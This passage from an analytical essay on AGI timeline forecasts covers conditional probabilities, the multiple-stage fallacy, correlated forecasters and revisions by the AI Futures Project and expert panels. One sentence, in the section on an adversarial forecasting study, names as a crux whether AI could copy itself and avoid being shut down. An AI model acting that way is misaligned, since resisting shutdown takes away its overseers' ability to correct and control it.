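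Christiano has moved much further since 2023. In a conversation with Patel, described in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. By superintelligence he means systems much better than people at almost everything, which is a higher bar than a SAR. He thought it plausible that automated research could compress ten years of progress into one, as in the last row of the labour table.

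In the previous two months, he had changed his mind about how fast this could go because of how well AI performed on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of news from METR and Anthropic about the pace of progress. He said his most obvious mistake as a forecaster had been to expect slower progress.

Both developments mainly concern work that is easy to check, so they are good evidence about AI research, much of which consists of code and measurable experiments. They are weaker evidence that AI will soon be better than people at almost everything, unless AI researchers also solve the problem of learning from scarce or ambiguous feedback. Christiano's one-in-three estimate therefore depends on more than a continuation of the trends METR measured.

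Patel also moved towards shorter timelines in November, according to Mowshowitz. This is compatible with his June argument that models master only the work their developers have prepared them for. AI companies have more data about AI research than about almost any other job, can grade much of the work automatically, and have a strong incentive to pay for the training. If Patel is right about how models learn, AI research should be one of the first kinds of expert work that AI masters.

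One heading in the transcript of the conversation reads "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience". Christiano's forecast can hold even if current models lack that ability, as long as they can help build a successor that has it.

Another question in the conversation is why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. One reason may be that some of the measured acceleration comes from unreleased models, which customers cannot yet buy. Companies also take time to change how they work. But growth could also be slowing because AI is improving fastest on checkable tasks and much more slowly on the rest of people's jobs. If revenue growth stays slow long after Anthropic releases those models, the last explanation will become more likely.

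## When the probabilities of separate steps can be multiplied

If AI is speeding up AI research, success in one part of the problem makes success in the other parts more likely. This complicates AGI forecasts that multiply the chances of separate advances, as the ten-step estimate does. Sanders acknowledged in 2023 that someone who expected rapid self-improvement would find his probabilities "too low and too independent".

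The chain rule allows the probabilities of dependent events to be multiplied, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Some critics objected that the events must be independent, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they used conditional probabilities. The dispute is therefore about whether they conditioned fully, and whether transformative AGI needs every step on their list.

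Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did make some large adjustments. In a world on track for transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power stations far faster than today. Sanders said that without this assumption, their 46% estimate for chips and electricity would have been much lower. Conditioning can also lower the final product. They think a world close to transformative AGI runs a higher risk of war, disruptive regulation and engineered pandemics, though a lower risk from natural pandemics.

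### Five events with a common cause

Suppose five milestones each have a 50% chance of happening by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all five happen by then is (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%.

Now suppose that all five depend partly on the general pace of AI research. Give each milestone a score

X = C + S,

where C is the shared pace and S is luck that affects only that milestone. C and the five values of S are independent draws from the same normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. A milestone happens if its score is above zero. Each still has a 50% chance, but any two scores now have a correlation of 1/2, because half of the variation in each comes from C.

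All five milestones happen if every S is greater than −C, which means −C is the smallest of the six numbers. Since the bell curve is symmetrical, −C behaves like one more draw from it, so each of the six is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance of all five milestones is therefore 1/6, or about 17%. The same reasoning gives 1/3 for two milestones, 1/4 for three and so on. Dividing each of these by the one before gives the conditional probabilities in the last column.

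| Milestones so far | Chance of all, if independent | Chance of all, with a common cause | Chance of the latest, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The conditional probabilities rise because each success is evidence that research is going well. Multiplying them gives the right answer. Using 1/2 for every milestone instead gives an answer five times too low. With ten milestones, it gives 1/1,024 instead of 1/11.

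A forecaster who raises each probability only half as far as the table requires still puts the chance of reaching all five milestones at about 8%, less than half the correct figure.

### How far the technical steps depend on each other

Better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper inference and more chips have many causes in common. A training method that needs less experience is itself a better algorithm, and algorithms that get the same ability from a smaller model make inference cheaper. Visible progress attracts the investment that pays for chip factories, and more chips allow more experiments. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, thought most of these steps looked like aspects of a single trend.

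The possible error is large. Suppose the probabilities for the five technical steps (60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%) had been unconditional, and the steps were as correlated as in the example. The chance that all five succeed would then be about 8%, calculated numerically, whereas simple multiplication gives 1.1%. After the discounts for war, regulation and other disruptions, the final answer would be about 3% instead of 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did condition their estimates, so the correction they need should be smaller. But they considered even 3% unlikely, and correlation could produce that figure without any change to the estimates for the individual steps.

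Erich Grunewald looked for places where they had adjusted too little. For example, they expected hardware to do a hundred times as much per dollar, but he pointed out that the existing trend would bring roughly that improvement in two decades anyway. He would have expected more in a world that had already found the algorithms for AGI and a way for it to learn quickly.

Sanders answered that an AGI can't help build the chips needed for its own training. He thought training an early AGI might take 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations, so the world would have to build much of that capacity first. Only earlier AI systems could help, and he doubted they would help enough. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, he reasoned, its roughly 400 employees could do the work of 800, but the tasks AI was bad at and a shortage of chips would soon hold them up. He thought even a fourfold gain in labour productivity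 might not be "all that path-breaking".

Cotra's formula for research at Anthropic implies that four times as much labour doubles the pace at which methods improve. If that doubling began in 2033, the decade to 2043 would bring as much improvement as 20 years at the earlier pace. Sanders guessed that ten more years would raise the chance of transformative AGI from 0.4% to 3%. Faster research would not speed up factories and robots as much, and his 0.4% already includes some acceleration, but his estimates still imply that a doubling would raise the chance substantially.

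### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a group of errors that make step-by-step estimates too low. His main example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump became the nominee.

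One surprising result can't prove that 2% was wrong. But anyone who had watched Trump survive four stages would have concluded that he was more popular than expected and raised their estimate of his chances in the last two. If the stages were correlated as in the example above, a 50% chance at each of the six would have given him a one-in-seven chance of surviving them all.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's full list of errors. Forecasters may use unconditional probabilities. Even if they know to use conditional ones, they may find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned from seeing every earlier stage succeed. They may overlook other routes to the same outcome. And people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can get a lower answer just by adding stages. If ten stages each have a 95% chance, they will all succeed about 60% of the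 time, but a cautious forecaster who puts each at 80% gets about 11%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defended their method by saying that they had tried to condition the probabilities properly and had described the steps generally enough for many kinds of AGI to satisfy them. They firmly ruled out only one route, an AGI that runs on something other than semiconductor chips from very expensive factories, and it is safe to rule that out for 2043.

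Their forecast of 41% for 2100 also suggests that multiplying the probabilities of ten steps need not produce a tiny number. Ten steps reach 41% if they average about 91%. The estimate for 2043 is low because its steps average only about 58%. This is a fair answer to the objection that the method fixes the result in advance, but the 58% may still be too low.

Sanders's weaker defence was that the low product came from "precisely our uncertainty" about the future. He thought the critics were overconfident because they were nearly sure of steps that he doubted. Uncertainty about ten unrelated things makes it unlikely that all ten will go well. But if most of the doubt is about one thing, such as how fast AI research will go, counting it at every step makes the product far too low.

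### What conversion funnels can show

Kaufman had a personal reason to defend step-by-step estimates, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.) Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He admitted that this is hard to do fully. His first version also had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons, which he later corrected.

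Kaufman's evidence in favour of multiplying came from business, where companies routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps called a conversion funnel. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement, 100 of them visit the shop's website, 20 put something in a basket and 10 pay. The shop multiplies 10%, 20% and 50% to get 1%. Kaufman says such estimates are much more accurate than guessing the final rate directly.

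Sales funnels work because the shop can measure conditional probabilities directly. It measures the last 50%, for example, only among people who have already filled a basket. We can't do the same for AGI, because nobody can observe a hundred worlds that have invented the algorithms for it and count how many go on to make inference cheap. The success of funnels therefore confirms that the arithmetic is sound, but it is little evidence that people can supply the right numbers for something that has never happened.

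Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), posted a week after the ten-step estimate, argues that the method gives systematically low answers, though its author was only about 75% confident in its claims. Christiano also doubted that the method would do well on historical cases, but said that a good record would outweigh his doubts.

Without such a record, a forecaster can at least check for contradictions. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of a war at 50%, and also gives 50% each to a war with Russia and a war with China. Those numbers are consistent only if one war never happens without the other. A critic of the ten-step estimate proposed a similar check: multiply the chance of strong pressure to develop AGI by the chance of success under such pressure. The critic found it hard to justify less than 10%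 for either. Sanders put the chance of such pressure at 100%, which leaves only the chance that a huge, well-funded effort will succeed by 2043. Someone who puts that chance at 20% but gets 0.4% from the ten steps has made a mistake, although the check can't show which estimate is wrong.

### When one factor can make up for another

Christiano's most important objection applies even if every probability is perfectly conditional. He compared the estimate to giving a 1/32 chance that the sum of five normal variables will be above its average, on the grounds that each variable has to be above its own average. But one very high value can make up for several low ones, and the sum is above its average half of the time.

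In the example above, all five milestone scores are above zero with probability 1/32 if they are independent, or 1/6 if they have a common cause. Their total is above zero with probability 1/2 in both cases, and this is the relevant probability if the arrival of AGI depends on the total rather than on every score.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that this didn't help. He was right, because conditioning accounts for how the requirements depend on each other but doesn't make an optional step necessary.

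Suppose, for example, that there will be enough computing for a large AI workforce if AGI needs a tenth of the expected computing per worker, or if factories make ten times as many chips, either of which would be enough. If each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of both is 25%, but the chance of at least one is 75%. Stein-Perlman thought the world probably already had enough chips for AGI by 2043, in which case the step would be unnecessary.

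The estimate is sounder on this point than its critics first thought. Sanders explained that he and Allyn-Feuer had averaged over a wide range of computing needs, so the possibility that AGI would need little computing did raise their probability of having enough chips. Christiano also withdrew part of his criticism when he saw that the inference step allowed for AIs far more efficient than the brain.

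Other trade-offs are harder to find in the ten steps. Christiano argued that a very capable AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies much better than a person's. If so, the 60% probability for robots should depend heavily on how capable the AI is. Cheap computing can also compensate for slow learning, so a separate threshold for learning speed is hard to justify where practice is easy to simulate.

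AI can't do some work, such as cleaning a house, without a robot of some kind, however cheap inference becomes. A forecaster can therefore reasonably treat adequate robots as a requirement for transformative AGI.

Other milestones require several fewer steps. One commenter noted that the contest's organisers cared mainly about threats to humanity's existence, and that an expensive AGI without robots could pose one. Removing the steps on cheap inference and robots raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 4%. Also removing the step on chips and electricity raises it to about 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's other probabilities are unchanged in these calculations, so the choice of milestone alone changes the estimate more than twentyfold.

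### Order in time and order in logic

The chain rule works with the steps in any order, not only the order in which they would happen. But each condition has to mean the same thing throughout the calculation. Ngo thought the ten-step estimate changed the meaning of a condition when it reached the disruptions.

If all five technical steps happen by 2043, the last will probably come shortly before the deadline. Ngo argued that this would leave very little time for a war or a depression to interfere, yet the estimate gives a 62% chance that something will.

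Sanders answered that the disruptions would come earlier. The first half of the calculation is the chance that transformative AGI would arrive if nothing interfered, and the second half is the chance that nothing interferes in a world otherwise on track. This interpretation is coherent and allows a war in 2030 to count. Ngo then pointed out that a world on track would look different from today's. Much of the estimate for war concerned a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. If other countries had massively expanded production by then, as the fifth step requires, losing Taiwan would do less harm. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said he and Allyn-Feuer might have relied too much on where factories are now.

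Regulation raises the same problem. Strict rules would probably slow both algorithms and chips, so Ngo expected less regulation in worlds where both were advancing quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected more, and governments would have stronger reasons to act if AI were close to doing most jobs. Both effects are plausible, and neither side established which is larger.

Disasters may also cause each other. One commenter suggested grouping all the delays together, since the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were linked. Sanders thought that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. If he is wrong, the discount for disasters is too large, because when disasters occur together, more possible futures have none. Multiplying the probabilities for the five disruption steps gives a 38% chance of avoiding all of them. In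 the extreme case, where all the derailing disasters occur in the same 30% of possible futures, that chance is 70%, and the final estimate rises from 0.4% to 0.7%.

None of this changes the forecast much. Even with no disruptions at all, the estimate is only 1.1%.

### Shocks that help

The ten steps allow for shocks that delay AGI but give no separate probability to shocks that speed it up. Christiano said that the 70% for war was really a correction to the earlier estimates, and that it would make sense to list corrections in the other direction too. Ngo used the word "rerailment" for an extreme event that puts a world back on track for transformative AGI by 2043. His examples were an international race like the space race, an expensive superintelligent AI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that leads to heavy investment in AGI.

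The probability of transformative AGI is then

P(on track) × P(not derailed) + P(not on track) × P(rerailed).

Ngo gave each helpful shock a 5% chance of rerailing a world that would otherwise miss the deadline. The chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With the rest of the numbers unchanged, the total is

0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 ≈ 0.14.

The estimate rises from 0.4% to 14%. If each helpful shock has only a 1% chance, the total is still about 3%. Sanders accepted that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly allowed for such scenarios, and said it would be "very reasonable" to do so.

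The calculation is so sensitive because almost all worlds miss the deadline in the original estimate. Harmful shocks can derail only the 1% of worlds that are on track, whereas helpful shocks can put some of the other 99% on track. The calculation also assumes that these rerailed worlds avoid war, regulation and the other disruptions. If they had the same 38% chance of doing so as other worlds, the total would be about 6% with a 5% probability for each shock, and 1.5% with a 1% probability for each.

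A probability of 5% is a bold claim here because it means that a single kind of shock is about five times as likely to bring AGI by 2043 as all of normal progress. Listing more ways to succeed can inflate an estimate, just as listing more requirements can shrink it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses this danger. Ten independent rerailments at 5% each would give a 40% chance of at least one. If the true figure were 1% each, the chance would be less than 10%.

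Ngo acknowledged that derailment might be easier, because most of the few worlds that are on track are only barely so, while many of the others miss by decades.

Sanders's figures for 2043 and 2053 allow a rough test. A shock that brought everything forward by ten years would raise the 2043 figure from 0.4% to 3%, a gain of 2.6 points. One that pushed everything back by ten years could remove at most 0.4 points. If a ten-year gain, a ten-year loss and no shock are equally likely, the average is

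(3% + 0% + 0.4%) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.1%.

So shocks that are equally likely to help and to hurt would nearly triple the estimate, because it is so low that it has more room to rise than to fall. Christiano had made the general point that strange events tend to slow technology but raise very small probabilities. The gain is far less than 35-fold, though. If the probability rises steadily from 3% in 2053 to 41% in 2100, it passes 14% in about 2067. To reach 14% by 2043, shocks would have to save about 24 years in every possible world, or more than that in some of them.

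Helpful and harmful shocks are probably not equally likely for every kind of event. Grunewald thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and almost no chance if the invasion began in 2041. He was more optimistic than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about economic crises. Past crises had no visible effect on the size of AI models, the amount of data used to train them or the strength of chess programs. He guessed that one crisis in ten would seriously derail progress, while they had assumed one in two. Using his estimate changes the final product by only about 4%, because they already thought a depression was unlikely.

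Of Ngo's three examples, the AI that makes scientific breakthroughs is the most likely to save decades. It is also the least like a shock, because many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in the ordinary course of progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they assumed early AGI would speed up the later steps, so adding such an AI to their estimate as a separate event would count some of its effect twice. It would be better to estimate how likely AI is to do most AI research by a given date, and then estimate the chances of better algorithms, faster learning and cheaper inference separately for the cases where it does and where it doesn't.

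## Why forecasters read the same evidence differently

Forecasters who combine their probabilities correctly can still predict AGI dates decades apart, because they start from different assumptions about how AI progress works. These assumptions, which make up a forecaster's world model, determine how far any new fact should change the forecast.

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | AGI is near) ÷ P(evidence | AGI is not near).

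Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They then learn that the price of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen tenfold in a year. Ana thinks computing is the bottleneck, so she gives such a fall an 80% chance if AGI will arrive within ten years and a 20% chance if it won't. Her odds therefore rise fourfold to 1 to 1, or 50%.

Ben thinks AI lacks a good enough method of learning. He thinks prices are almost as likely to fall if no one finds one (45%) as if someone does (50%), so his estimate rises only from 20% to 22%. Cara gives each of the two views an even chance of being right, which puts her estimate at 33%.

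The numbers are invented but reasonable, and all three have reasoned correctly from them. A different fact could reverse the pattern. If a model learned an unfamiliar office job in a week from a few corrections, Ben would have to change his mind far more than Ana.

Real forecasters disagree in the same way about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people with long timelines may expect scores to rise as quickly as everyone else does, but doubt that the scores measure progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks. When METR showed in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing exponentially, many readers took this as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure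 AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study had little to do with AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

Forecasters' earlier expectations also affect how they read new evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so METR's November estimate for Anthropic gave him a reason to change his forecast. Mowshowitz had already expected roughly what METR found, so he needed to change his own forecast very little.

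### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring opposing forecasters closer to agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 participants who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so the results are only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive.

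The participants read background material, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

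Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the answer to even one of the best questions would narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

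Part of the explanation is that a forecaster's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning the answer to a near-term question. Suppose a concerned forecaster whose estimate is 20% gives a 30% chance that METR will find the dangerous ability, and would move to 40% if it did. If METR doesn't find it, the forecaster must move to about 11%, because 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4% = 20%. If a sceptic also gives the finding a 30% chance, neither estimate is expected to change on average, so the expected gap between them does not shrink. A near-term question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two forecasters also disagree about its answer.

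Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

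One commenter offered a less psychological explanation for the last difference. People who expect a break with the past need a longer argument than people who expect continuity, who can just point to the past. The study had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how much world models matter among forecasters in general.

### Forecasts with their milestones attached

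The institute also runs a much larger panel, which asks about AGI directly. The latest results on that question, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), come from a survey in April and May 2026, six months before the METR report. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it can cost up to five times as much as human labour. (A footnote gives a stricter definition, which requires the system to beat the top human performance on most tasks.)

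The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Quoting the 2050 date without that assumption makes the experts seem more confident than they are. Their numbers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), reaching 50% only in about 2057.

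Asking people to predict what others will agree on can also cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report on the panel, needed correcting because of an error about such a question.

The superforecasters' answers fit Epoch AI's point about benchmarks. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected, but their median forecast for AGI was 2047. They evidently see long software tasks as only a small part of the progress needed for AGI.

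Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, are much earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The definition they used has four conditions, one of which is that the AI can assemble a model car. An easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, had a date of October 2027, according to jdinkla's list of predictions.

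In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He forecasts actual use separately, giving even odds that AI will take less than ten more years to do half of those jobs. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

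| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Outperforms most professionals at all non-physical work | 50% by 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | Same | 50% by 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| Metaculus | December 2025 | "Weakly general" AI | October 2027 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including a robotics test | 50% by 2033 |
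| Scott Alexander | 2026 | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Differing definitions explain little of the gap between the expert panel and the AI Futures Project, although Wesney (2026) argues in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* that most disputes about timelines are about definitions. Definitions can still move a date by decades, as in the survey of AI academics, where the median was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

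The fairest comparison uses forecasts from the spring of 2026, before the METR report. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was then about mid-2029, and Lifland's was about mid-2033. TED-AI has to match the best experts in nearly all cognitive work, whereas the panel's AGI has to beat only the 90th percentile. If the two groups agreed about the technology, the AI Futures Project should have had the later dates. Instead, its dates were 17 to 21 years earlier than the panel's 2050, and even earlier relative to 2057.

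The panel requires a commercial product at a limited price, but with prices falling 5- to 13-fold a year, that requirement would usually add only a year or two to the forecast. Some panellists may also have allowed for regulation or a deliberate pause. That still leaves a disagreement of well over a decade about how AI will develop.

### One model with very different answers

People who use the same model and data can get very different dates. The first version of the AI Futures Project's model extended METR's measurements of task length to predict when an automated coder would arrive. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues called this approach a huge weakness, partly because people strongly disagree about whether task length grows faster than exponentially as training computation and methods improve. They wrote that this disagreement could lead to "vastly different predictions".

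Forecasters can accept the same data but assume different growth patterns. As a simplified example, suppose AI can complete three-hour tasks today and that length doubles in the next four months. Every later doubling also takes four months if growth is exponential, but if growth is faster than exponential, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before, so the next two would take 3.6 and 3.24 months.

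| Task length needed (2,000 hours = one year of work) | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One year of work | 38 months | 25 months |
| 20 years of work | 55 months | 31 months |
| Any length at all | Never | 40 months |

In the last column, the doublings never take more than 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total, however many there are. The task length an automated coder requires therefore hardly matters to a forecaster who assumes this kind of growth, but a longer requirement can add years to a forecast that assumes exponential growth. The two patterns are also hard to tell apart at first. Four doublings take 16 months under exponential growth and about 14 under the faster pattern, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

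For this reason, Lifland and colleagues now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at a steady rate. The time until an automated coder is then

doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. The gain would therefore take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, reaching that level in May 2028 if counted from August 2026. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after an adjustment, the date would be November 2027. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. These differences are much smaller than those in the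 table.

Adding one feature to a model can have a similar effect. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast compared the computing power AGI might need with what developers could afford. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that when, in 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility of AI improving itself, the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043.

### How the medians moved later, then earlier

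The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how unstable such dates can be. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) put the arrival of AGI in the year the team considered most likely. The team's medians were later, because a distribution with a long tail of late dates has its median after its peak. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing but had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland told AXRP that moving the scenario back a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

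The table shows their medians for AGI, which they define as TED-AI. The figures up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about 1.5 years from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
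| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026, the whole team put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, which implies another large move towards earlier dates.

Lifland's date first moved later because the team corrected its model and evidence showed that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. A new version of the model then moved the date even later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

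Simple exponential growth gives a rough estimate of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Starting from tasks of 1.5 hours, AI needs about 12 doublings to reach tasks that take three years of work. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 takes about 18 months off the forecast, and lowering the requirement from three years to one takes off another six. Most of the reduction therefore came from a faster measured trend, and a smaller part from a judgement about one model.

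Press reports made the revisions harder to follow. Observer (2026) wrote that the team had pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. Those years match the team's medians for the automated coder at the time, while its medians for AGI were the end of 2030 and early 2035. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* says that several newspapers also exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one.

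Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should already have made it, so it is reasonable for revisions to go in both directions. The older forecasts look worse by that standard. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024, almost without a reversal. Both seem to have updated too slowly in those years. The swings since April 2025 suggest a different problem, which is that a few months of data or a corrected model can move the median by several years.

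### How many forecasts a group is worth

Several forecasters who agree provide strong evidence only if they could have been wrong in different ways. Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of r. Their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. This is their effective number. Six forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 count as 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2. Adding more forecasters of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, the same six would count as three.

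Nobody can measure this correlation directly for an event that happens once, but the forecasters who expect AGI soon have much in common. The six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's November update used one model and much of the same data. In August, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In mid-2024, Lifland moved his forecast to an earlier date, and he thinks this was at least partly because he spent time with people who had shorter timelines. Alexander, whose forecast appears separately in the table above, co-wrote *AI 2027*.

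Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the people raising the alarm "a small world" and notes that Cotra and Paul Christiano are married. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern on both sides of their study, where one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its peers would change their minds.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because extrapolations from task length, programmer speed-ups and revenue gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its existing views.

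The November shifts depend heavily on METR's report about Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call it the "single biggest source" of their change. Croxton's article on Sentinel appeared two weeks after the report, so that group's new date may also depend on it. Outsiders cannot check most of the report's key evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. The Associated Press reports that METR's researchers also disagreed on some points. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Mother Jones notes that critics question its independence because it relies on Anthropic for access.

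Doubts about the report should weaken its effect without cancelling it. Suppose a forecaster would put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at 25% without the report and at 60% if METR is right. With 70% confidence in METR, the estimate is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% ≈ 50%.

If six forecasters base this calculation on METR's report and the report is wrong, all six will be wrong. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond that report.

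Christiano also relied on AI's results in mathematics, which don't depend on Anthropic's private data. Mowshowitz relied largely on the AI companies' public statements about themselves. Those statements are separate from the internal data a company shows METR, but both could give too favourable a picture of its progress.

Agreement among sceptics should be discounted in the same way, because many rely on one argument, that success on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of success on messy work. Ten articles that repeat this argument provide little more evidence than one. Superforecasters may likewise share the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the recent record suggests that their errors are correlated. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated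 it the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

A large panel does not remove errors that its members share. If the errors of 300 experts have an average pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average forecast is about as reliable as that of 3.3 independent forecasters. Todd's comparison covers short-term progress, so it gives only limited support to early dates for AGI, but it is a reason not to treat a survey median as a summary of hundreds of independent judgements.

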